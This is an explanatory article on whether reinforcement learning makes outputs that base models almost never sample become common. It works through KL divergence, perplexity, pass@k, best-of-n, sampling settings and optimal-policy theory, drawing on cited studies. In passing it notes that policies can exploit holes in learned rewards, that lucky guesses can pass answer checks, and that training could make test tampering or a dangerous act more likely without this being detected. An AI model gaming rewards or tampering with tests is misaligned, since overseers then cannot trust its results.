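# Evidence that reinforcement learning moves models to outputs their base models almost never sample

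## Base models, reinforcement learning and what "almost never" means

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing. The model at that point, before reinforcement learning, is called the base model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes a model do reliably what the base model already did occasionally, or whether it can also bring out wording, strategies and solutions that the base model would almost never produce, even if sampled many times. Much of the disagreement is about what "almost never" means.

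The base model is the model a reinforcement learning run starts from, because the comparison is with that starting point. Many runs start from a model that has already been fine-tuned on demonstrations (questions paired with good answers). In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model that has only learned to predict text may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

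### Token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates these numbers and divides each result by their total, which yields positive probabilities that sum to one. In an example from *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022), OpenAI's early model GPT-2 assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". All other tokens, including "was" and "'s", share the remaining 0.04.

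To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole output is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A model and a prompt together define a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and each run samples one output from it.

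### The training loop

Reinforcement learning calls this distribution the policy. In each round the policy produces several answers to each of a batch of prompts, a scoring procedure gives every answer a number (the reward), and an update shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. The next round samples from the policy with its new weights. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of the family, the update follows the average over the sampled answers of

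$$r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the policy's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\nabla\log\pi$ is the change in the weights that would most increase the probability of $y$. An answer with a reward of zero contributes nothing. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the estimated update is therefore zero unless the batch happens to contain a right answer, as Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, point out.

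Lambert reports that many developers sample each training problem beforehand, say 16 times, and keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time. This is sensible, but it weakens much of the evidence, because a run that trains only on problems the base model often solves is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can lead to outputs the base model almost never samples.

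Some rewards are learned. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, and its prediction is the score. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. No fixed check can measure how clear or helpful an explanation is, so a reward model has to estimate it. Other rewards are programmatic, meaning a fixed check computes them. For example, when the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, it writes out its working and a final answer, and a short program extracts that answer and returns 1 if it equals 77. For code, the check is usually a suite of tests.

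A learned reward gives a graded score to any string, including strings very unlike those the reward model was trained on. Some change to the output will nearly always raise the score, but it may not be a change anyone wanted. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, warns that a learned reward is an approximation with holes that a policy can find. A pass-or-fail check is harder to fool but gives no guidance until an output passes. It also has gaps, because a program that checks only the final number gives a lucky guess the same reward as a proof.

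### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling uses a reward without any training. The software draws n answers from the model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert stresses that the underlying model does not change.

If a good answer has probability $p$ under the base model, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 1,000 draws give a 63 per cent chance of at least one good answer, and 3,000 give 95 per cent. If $p$ is one in a billion, 1,000 draws give about one chance in a million, and the next 1,000 have the same chance because they come from the same distribution. In reinforcement learning, training on the first batch changes the model that produces the second, so an output that the base model almost never samples may become likely enough to appear after some number of rounds.

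The base model's probabilities still matter a great deal. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "coverage" to mean the probability mass that a pretrained model places on good answers, and argue that coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n and later training to succeed. Huang and colleagues add that the current policy's coverage governs each training step, and that this coverage may be much better or much worse than the base model's.

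Best-of-n sampling can turn up strange, high-scoring outputs even when the model hasn't changed. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), this can happen when the scores of wrong answers vary widely, because with enough draws the top score goes to a wrong answer that the reward model overrates. Finding such an output after reinforcement learning therefore shows that the reward is faulty, but showing that training made the output common requires a comparison with the base model.

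### Why zero is the wrong test

The modest view of reinforcement learning is usually stated in terms of a model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) describes updates with checked rewards as amplifying outputs that already succeed, with the gain coming largely from redistribution "within the model's existing support". Read literally, that phrase is true of any training result, because a softmax never returns exactly zero and so every finite string in the vocabulary lies in the support of every model.

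Pretraining also discourages models from assigning probabilities near zero, because the penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Hewitt and colleagues therefore describe a trained model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and a small, nearly uniform component over the whole vocabulary, which limits the penalty for unexpected tokens. Theorists often assume full support. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) makes this assumption for the fixed model from which it measures divergence.

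*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes nominal support, which training leaves unchanged, from empirical support, which is what a model produces at least once within a stated number of samples. The paper defines empirical support over questions, so a question belongs to a model's empirical support if at least one of n sampled answers passes the check.

A claim that a model "never" produces an output depends on how many samples were drawn. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on a single try, the problem will enter its empirical support about 2.5 per cent of the time with 256 samples and about 56 per cent of the time with 8,192. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 8,192 independent samples is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate of up to $3.7\times10^{-4}$, or roughly one in 2,700. Sampling alone therefore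 can't show whether the true rate is close to that limit or closer to one in a trillion.

Probabilities can become exactly zero when software truncates the distribution before sampling, as it often does. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and sets the rest to zero. With p at 0.95, GPT-2 can continue "My name" only with "is", because that token alone has a probability of 0.96. Wu and colleagues evaluated both base and trained models with p at 0.95. At that setting, a solution that needs even one token outside the retained set is unreachable however many samples are drawn, even if the untruncated base model would occasionally write it. The comparison is still fair because both models use the same setting, and the paper's definition of support takes the sampling settings into account.

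### One exact string

A tiny probability under the base model is not enough to show that reinforcement learning produced a text the base model would not write, because the base model's own long texts also have tiny probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's ordinary prose has an average log-probability of −2 nats per token, where one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. An ordinary text of 100 tokens then has probability $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The base model will almost certainly never write that exact text again, and the same is true of everything else it writes at that length.

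Individual answers from reasoning models are even less probable. On mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.44 nats per token and an average answer length of 10,422 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the small model that is the main base model in their study. The product is about 4,600 nats, so a typical answer has a probability of around $10^{-2000}$ under the model that wrote it.

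A claim that an output is rare has to concern either a kind of output or a ratio of probabilities, rather than the probability of a single string. A kind might be all correct solutions to a problem, all answers in a certain dialect, or all attempts to tamper with the tests. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings in it, which may be large even though each one is negligible. The ratio is how much more probable the trained model makes a text than the base model did. The average logarithm of this ratio over the trained model's outputs is the KL divergence, the field's usual measure of distance between the two models.

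The ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's can also be huge for ordinary text. If a policy collapses onto a single ordinary 100-token answer from the base model and repeats it every time, the ratio for that string is about $10^{87}$. The natural check is whether the base model assigns the policy's text a lower average log-probability per token than it assigns its own samples.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

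Writers on this subject switch freely between three claims: that the policy's text is unlikely under the base model, that its behaviour is rare in the base model, and that it solves problems the base model cannot. Each can be true without the others. If a policy gives the same answers as before but in a private shorthand, only its text has become unlikely. A policy might also complete a long task in which each step is likely under the base model, but the base model seldom gets every step right. If a task has 20 independent steps, a model with a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right completes it about once in 1,250 tries, while a model with a 99 per cent chance completes it 82 per cent of the time.

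Running a base model over a text shows how likely the model is to sample that text. Wu and colleagues did something close to this with ProRL, a model that Nvidia researchers made by prolonged reinforcement learning on the small DeepSeek model. They took written solutions to olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved and compared the two models' perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average number of nats per token. On solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, perplexity fell from 1.41 under the base model to 1.28 under ProRL. Over 1,000 tokens, that difference compounds to a factor of about $10^{42}$ in the text's probability. This is weak evidence, because the solutions came from another model and the study lists only three such problems for ProRL on the olympiad benchmark.

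For behaviour, the evidence is how often a model succeeds, or does whatever act is in question, over many samples. The same study has much firmer numbers here. One task asks for a colouring of a 20-point graph in which no two linked points share a colour. ProRL solved 88 per cent of these puzzles on a single try and the base model solved none. The base model solved 76 per cent with 2,048 tries per puzzle and 90 per cent with 4,096. So on most of the puzzles the base model could already succeed but rarely did, and training made success routine. Lambert similarly describes behaviours that work "sparingly" in the base model becoming robust through this training.

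Counts of this kind depend on which answers the checker accepts. Wu and colleagues found that the base model put spaces between the letters of palindromes and wrote fractions in the wrong notation, while ProRL, which had been trained on tasks from the same collection, mostly kept to the expected format. They cleaned up the answers before scoring them. Otherwise, formatting differences would have accounted for part of the apparent rarity of correct answers from the base model.

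The claim about unsolvable problems is the strongest of the three and the hardest to support, because it requires showing that the base model cannot solve them at all. On a set of dice problems, the base model had solved 54 per cent after 2,048 tries each and all of them after 8,192, so the smaller budget would have made the rest look unsolvable. On another task, boxnet, ProRL still led the base model by 49 per cent to 35 after 16,384 tries. This is better evidence of new ability, but only relative to that budget. Large budgets can also lead to the opposite error of crediting the base model with problems it cannot really solve, because when the checker tests only final answers, more tries give the model more chances to guess correctly.

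The choice of base model affects all of these results. The small DeepSeek model had already been fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. Before ProRL's training began, the small model therefore probably already had some of what reinforcement learning might have added to a raw model.

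## How the distance from a base model is measured

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the policy's outputs, has the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the base model, $x$ is the prompt, and the sum runs over every possible output $y$. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every output, and positive otherwise. At 3 nats, outputs sampled from the policy are, on geometric average, about 20 times as probable under the policy as under the base model.

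The result depends on which model's outputs are averaged over. Suppose the base model does something in one answer out of a million, the policy does it in 99 out of 100, and nothing else changes. Averaging over the policy's outputs gives 13.6 nats. Averaging over the base model's outputs, with the ratio inverted, gives only 4.6 nats, because almost none of those outputs show the new behaviour and the average mainly reflects how much rarer the old behaviour has become. Research on reinforcement learning normally uses the policy's outputs, which is the right choice for finding outputs that training has made common. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes this direction as penalising the policy for putting probability where the reference model would not. It also notes that the term "KL distance" is loose because KL is not a true metric.

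A KL figure from a training log may not measure distance from the base model. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. Wu and colleagues mention that ProRL's developers periodically reset the reference model during training, so a later KL figure may not measure the full distance from the starting model.

### Estimating KL from samples

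Researchers estimate KL by sampling because there are too many possible outputs to sum over. They draw many outputs from the policy. For each output, they subtract the base model's log-probability for each token from the policy's and add up the differences. They then average these totals across the outputs.

An estimate of KL from a few samples can easily be negative, even though the true KL never is. Suppose the policy gives two answers equally often, while the base model gives them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The true KL is 0.51 nats. A sample of the first answer contributes log(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and a sample of the second contributes log(0.5/0.1), or 1.61. The average approaches the true KL as the number of samples grows, but it is negative if the first few samples are all the first answer.

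Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained a way to reduce this noise. Half the square of the log-ratio is always positive and usually varies less, but it is biased, and in this example it averages 0.73. A corrected version, which the field calls k3, is

$$r-1-\log r,\qquad r=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The average of $r$ over the policy's samples is 1, so the term $r-1$ averages to zero and introduces no bias. The two answers now contribute 0.21 and 0.81, which average to the correct 0.51.

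This works well when the models are close, but the outputs that matter here come from policies that have moved far from the base model. In the one-in-a-million example, 99 samples out of 100 give a k3 value of 12.8 and the remaining one gives about 94, so k3 varies more than four times as much as the plain log-ratio. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) also reports experiments in which the existing alternatives to the plain estimator did not meaningfully reduce variance, and in some cases their variance was unbounded. The paper proposes an estimator that still samples texts from the policy but, at each position, computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of relying on the sampled token. This estimator is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than the plain estimator's.

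Developers also use these estimates during training, as a penalty that discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), some of the most popular algorithms put k3 directly into the training loss, where its gradient is a biased estimate of the true KL gradient. A KL penalty in a training recipe therefore doesn't establish how far the policy moved, and someone has to measure the distance after training.

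PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a manual page for one implementation, warns that the KL estimate is unbiased only when the tokens are samples from the model in question. On text from any other source, the result is still positive but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

### Nats add up over tokens

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The KL of a whole output is therefore the sum of the expected divergences at each token, and it tends to grow with length. The summarizer described in the later section on learned rewards reached about 250 nats. Over a 50-token summary, that is 5 nats per token, so each token is on average about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the base model. Over a 5,000-token solution, 250 nats is 0.05 per token, so each token is on average only 1.05 times as probable.

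KL equals the average negative log-probability, in nats, that the base model assigns to the policy's text, minus the policy's entropy. Entropy is never negative, so that average must be at least as large as the KL. For the 50-token summary, a KL of 250 nats therefore means an average of at least 5 nats per token under the base model, compared with about 2 for ordinary prose in the earlier illustration. If that illustration is roughly right, this is enough to show that the summary is unusual for the base model. For the 5,000-token solution, the same KL means an average of at least 0.05 nats per token, which even very predictable text exceeds.

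Training often changes the length of outputs as well, so a total KL is hard to interpret without that length. DAPO-32B is a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-32B. On the mathematics benchmarks that Wu and colleagues used, its answers average 4,989 tokens, while the base model's average 1,426. If the two models differed by a constant 0.05 nats per token, the total KL would be 71 nats at the base model's average length and 249 nats at DAPO-32B's.

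### Best-of-n on the same scale

The outputs that best-of-n sampling returns have their own distribution, and the KL of that distribution from the base model has a simple formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best-of-$n$ outputs gives the formula. This assumes that no two outputs tie, and ties make the true figure smaller.

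*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used the formula to put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on the same axis, with n as high as 60,000. The table also gives the chance that n draws from the base model include at least one output of a kind that has a one-in-a-million probability per draw.

| n | KL in nats | Chance of including a one-in-a-million output |
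|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |
| 10^109 | 250 | practically certain |

KL grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, so matching 250 nats would take about 10^109 draws. Drawing a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would give a KL of about 60 nats.

A policy at 250 nats has the same KL from its base model as best-of-n with 10^109 samples, but the two methods could produce quite different text. Best-of-n returns whichever of the base model's samples the scorer rates highest, and it can't make any output more than n times as probable as it was. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and a policy could reach 250 nats by repeating one stock phrase. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement in score, and they advise against using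 KL to compare how strongly different methods optimize.

### How KL can mislead

A large change in behaviour can correspond to a small KL. Wu and colleagues prove that if the base model produces some kind of output with probability $c$, a policy can make it certain with a KL of $-\log c$. The policy reaches this minimum by discarding all other outputs and keeping the relative probabilities of outputs of that kind unchanged. For $c=10^{-6}$, the minimum is 13.8 nats. Making the behaviour appear half the time takes 6.2 nats.

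Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL of 5.9 nats from the base model. A policy with the same KL could show this one-in-a-million behaviour in about 48 per cent of its answers, but best-of-1,000 can show it in at most 0.1 per cent, because the other 99.9 per cent of batches contain no example to choose.

KL is also an average, so behaviour that remains uncommon contributes little to it. Suppose training raises the probability of a dangerous act from one in a trillion to one in a thousand, which may be far too high for such an act. The KL can still be as low as 0.02 nats after this billionfold increase, and a few hundred samples from the policy will probably contain no instance of the act.

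A large KL can also come from changes nobody would care about. If the base model chooses between "but" and "however" with equal probability and the policy always writes "but", each such choice adds 0.69 nats. Twenty of them add 13.9 nats, slightly more than making the one-in-a-million behaviour certain. A 5,000-token answer with one such choice every 50 tokens would accumulate 69 nats from style alone. Gao and colleagues note more generally that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially.

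### Perplexity and token-level measures

To test more directly whether the policy's text is unusual, one can compare its perplexity under the base model with that of the base model's own samples. Unlike KL, perplexity leaves out the policy's entropy. If a policy always gives the same ordinary 100-token answer, at 1 nat per token under the base model, the KL is 100 nats but the perplexity is only 2.7, compared with 7.4 for text at 2 nats per token.

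Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use perplexity in this way to argue that trained models' solutions already lie within the base model's distribution. But perplexity averages over every token. One decisive token with a base probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by about 1.4 per cent, so the solution can have low perplexity even though the base model would almost never choose that token.

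Perplexity also depends heavily on the source of the text. Wu and colleagues looked at problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, that neither the base model nor ProRL had solved. The base model's perplexity was 1.82 on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 8.76 on solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The base model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which probably explains much of the gap. So a high perplexity may reflect an unfamiliar writing style more than an unfamiliar method.

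To find where a change happens, researchers compare the two models token by token. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, take texts that the trained policy wrote and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_0+\pi)$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the next-token distributions and $M$ is their average. The result is the same if $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are swapped, and it never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), even when one distribution gives a token zero probability and the other doesn't. That matters in this study because the main comparisons use distributions truncated by top-p, for which KL may be undefined.

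The upper limit on Jensen–Shannon divergence keeps a few extreme positions from dominating the average, but it also obscures how extreme they are. If training makes a token certain that previously had a probability of one in 100, the divergence is 0.67. If the previous probability was one in a million, it is 0.69. The corresponding KL values are 4.6 and 13.8. A high Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore shows that the two models' predictions differ at that position, but not whether the base model would sample the new token occasionally or almost never.

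Meng and colleagues also look up base probabilities directly. At each position where the Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeds 0.1, they take the policy's most likely token and check whether its base probability falls below a threshold such as 0.01. The result depends on the threshold and the positions chosen. A token with a base probability of 0.01 is sampled once in every 100 draws on average, which is too often to count as "almost never". But a solution that depends on 20 tokens with base probabilities of 0.02 each has a probability of about $10^{-34}$ along that path, even though none of those tokens falls below the 0.01 threshold.

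All these token-level comparisons give the base model the text the policy has written so far. Once the policy has written an unusual opening, the base model may assign the continuation a fairly high probability. The statistics may then show only one or two improbable tokens, even if the base model would almost never have produced that opening.

### Behaviour rates and pass@k

Counting how often each model shows a behaviour avoids the problem of wording, because any text that shows the behaviour is included, however it is worded. But this requires a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. If a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary answer in 1,000, a base model that never shows the behaviour will appear to show it 0.1 per cent of the time.

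For problems with checkable answers, the usual count is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If one answer is correct with probability $p$, this is $1-(1-p)^k$. Researchers don't know $p$, and substituting the observed share of correct answers gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard unbiased method draws $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, counts the $c$ correct ones, and computes

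$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@$k$ estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ sampled answers that contain at least one correct answer. With 10 answers, 2 of them correct, the estimate for pass@5 is 0.78. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.67.

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if it would be hard to pick out from the wrong ones. Yue and colleagues chose it over best-of-n because a faulty scorer might discard the only correct answer. In mathematics, however, pass@k also counts final answers that are correct by luck. They therefore checked by hand the reasoning on very hard problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, where a model's answers were right less than 5 per cent of the time. The base model had solved 25 such problems and had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24. On the harder AIME 2024 problems,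 it had valid reasoning for 5 of the 6 they could judge. This is reassuring, but the AIME sample is very small. They also point out that drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, so a pass@k result means little unless k is realistic.

An average pass@k can also hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter base model and its trained version each solved 12 of 50 questions on a test of correcting typing errors. Only 10 of those questions were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two.

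The upper limit quoted earlier for a problem with no successes in 8,192 samples comes from a simple formula. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the rate $u$ at which $n$ failures in a row would happen 5 per cent of the time:

$$(1-u)^n=0.05,\qquad u=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,024 samples, $u$ is 0.29 per cent, or about one in 340. The base model may therefore still solve an "unsolved at pass@1024" problem once in every few hundred attempts. Out of 100 problems with a true success rate of one in 1,000, about 36 would appear unsolved. Showing directly that the success rate on a single problem is below one in a million takes about three million samples without a success.

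### Sampling settings

The way researchers sample from a base model also affects what it appears unable to do. The temperature, $T$, divides the network's scores before the softmax, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. Temperatures below 1 shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative has 0.01. At a temperature of 0.6, the alternative's probability drops to about one in 2,100. The probability of a solution that needs three such tokens falls from one in a million to about one in ten billion.

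Top-p truncation at 0.95 then removes the alternative. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used this truncation with a temperature of 0.6. These settings are sensible for getting good answers, but they make it harder to see the base model's rare outputs. Raising the temperature makes rare tokens more common, but it does this at every position, which can spoil a long solution.

Changing the temperature also produces KL without any training. For example, a text might have 1,000 positions, each a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 shifts those probabilities to about 0.80 and 0.20, and the KL between the two versions of the same model is 28 nats. Anyone estimating the distance between a policy and its base model needs to state which settings each log-probability refers to, especially if the texts were sampled at one setting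 and the probabilities computed at another.

The measured distance also depends on the prompt. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, often does better after a few worked examples that show it what kind of answer should follow. Yue and colleagues left such examples out so that the base and trained models would face the same prompt. They found that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical replies, but still solved difficult problems with enough samples. If a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its answers, but only one in 20 of those puts the result where the checker looks for it, the measured success rate is 0.1 per cent. Training could then raise the score twentyfold just by teaching the format.

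Limits on answer length can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens per answer. On AIME 2024, their main base model used an average of 16,363 tokens and ProRL used 7,786. The 16,384-token limit that Yue and colleagues set for their own models would probably have cut off many of the base model's answers before they reached a result, and far fewer of ProRL's.

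## Theory: how training can make a rare output common

Many reinforcement learning recipes maximise the policy's average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The constant β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. With β at 0.1, a change that adds one nat improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

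### The best policy under a KL penalty

This objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and treat each output's probability as a separate variable, with all of them summing to one. Moving a little probability onto output $y$ changes the objective at the rate

$$R(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)$$

At the optimum this rate is the same for every output, because otherwise moving probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the result. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

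$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. The best policy is the base model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one.

Because the reward is in the exponent, small differences in reward can have large effects. Suppose one output receives 1 point more than every other output, and β is 0.1. Its odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the base model produces it once in 10,000 answers, the best policy produces it in about 69 per cent of answers. The KL is then 5.7 nats, so the penalty is 0.57 and the net gain is 0.12. Raising the output's share to 90 per cent would add 0.21 to the average reward but 0.23 to the penalty, so the net gain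 would be smaller.

With the same settings, an output that starts at a probability of one in a million reaches only 2.2 per cent. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, to about 485 million, and raises that output's probability to 99.8 per cent.

A pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the best policy keeps passing answers in the same proportions as the base model does. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches the base model's distribution restricted to passing answers. Sampling from the base model until an answer passes gives the same restricted distribution without training. If one in a million of the base model's answers passes, this takes a million draws on average, while the ideal trained policy needs one.

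Learned rewards can favour much stranger outputs because their scores are not limited to two values. A score 3 points above the rest multiplies an output's odds by about $10^{13}$ when β is 0.1.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives a positive probability to every output that the reference model does, and concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. This guarantee is very weak, because a policy that gives the same answer 99.8 per cent of the time can still satisfy it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy to concentrate on few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

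### Finding the output

The formula describes where training would ideally end. In practice, the policy learns from the outputs it samples, so a rare output can be very hard to reach.

Suppose an output has a base probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while every other output earns 0. If each update could take all possible outputs into account, the formula, with β at 2 and the current policy in place of the base model, would multiply the odds of this output by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. To reach a probability of 50 per cent, the odds must grow about a millionfold. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8 and each update adds 0.5 to the log odds, so the output would pass 50 per cent after 28 updates. Because these small steps compound, a recipe that limits only the size of each step, with no penalty for distance from the base model, could continue well past this point.

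If each update uses 1,024 samples, the output appears on average once in every 977 updates. Until it does, every reward is zero and nothing in the data favours it. There is a 37 per cent chance that it still hasn't appeared after 977 updates. If the run spreads its samples over 64 prompts, with 16 answers to each, it has to return to the relevant prompt about 62,500 times, on average, before the output appears. This is usually called the exploration problem, and here finding the output takes far longer than learning it would.

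A rare output's probability may change before the policy samples it, through training on other outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, distinguish this indirect change from the direct change that follows when the policy samples an output. Raising one output's probability lowers others, because the probabilities sum to one, and a change to one text can carry over to similar texts. Whether these effects make a rare output more likely depends on what it has in common with the outputs that training already rewards.

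They are mainly interested in the reverse problem, making rare bad outputs even rarer. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" without toxic language. They limited completions to two tokens to compute the exact probability of a completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the policy now seldom sampled those words. A method that used a second model to find low-scoring completions reduced the probability much further, with almost no difference in average reward. The experiment is tiny, but it shows directly that training can barely change the probability of a rare output even when the reward clearly distinguishes it.

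### Partial credit

A reward that gives partial credit can let a model start learning before it ever samples the full rare output. Suppose the one-in-a-million output depends on six independent choices, each of which the base model gets right 10 per cent of the time. If the reward is a sixth of a point for each right choice, instead of 1 point only when all six are right, the model can learn from the first batch, because about 102 of the 1,024 answers get any given choice right and those answers score higher on average.

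With exact updates of the same strength as before, the odds of getting each choice right grow by a factor of $e^{1/12}$, or about 1.09, per update. After 27 updates, the policy gets each choice right slightly more than half the time. It then gets all six right in nearly 2 per cent of its answers, or about 19 times per batch, which is often enough for even an all-or-nothing reward to work from there. Training has made the rare output likely by first making more common, partly successful outputs more likely.

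Rewarding partial success can make a rare output common only if partial success leads towards full success. If the partial answer with the highest reward doesn't lead to a full one, the policy may settle there. A learned reward nearly always favors some outputs over others, but it may favor the wrong ones.

### Why rarely sampled tokens move slowly

The exact updates above are more powerful than those of policy-gradient algorithms, the family that includes REINFORCE. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, work out what such an algorithm does to a single token's logit, the number the network computes before the softmax. They use the advantage $A$, which is how far a token's reward lies above or below the average of the samples it is compared with. If the policy samples token $v$, the update raises its logit by

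$$\eta\,A(v)\,(1-\pi(v))$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a rare token $1-\pi(v)$ is almost 1, so a rare token that does appear gets nearly the largest possible push. The difficulty is how seldom it appears. Averaged over everything the policy might sample, the change is

$$\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)A(u)\Big]$$

The token's own probability multiplies the whole expression, so a token with a probability of one in a million moves, on average, about 10,000 times more slowly than one with the same advantage and a probability of one in 100.

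Even with unlimited samples, a token that starts out rarer takes longer to become common. Consider a choice between two tokens, one that earns 1 and one that earns 0, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the better token starts at 1 per cent, following the average update takes it to 50 per cent in about 540 steps. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about five million steps. For small starting probabilities $p$, the number of steps is roughly proportional to $1/p$, whereas in the exact update it was proportional to the logarithm of $1/p$.

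Practical algorithms such as GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, partly offset this. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. One success in a group of 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, so a rare success counts for more, but the policy still learns nothing from a group with no successes.

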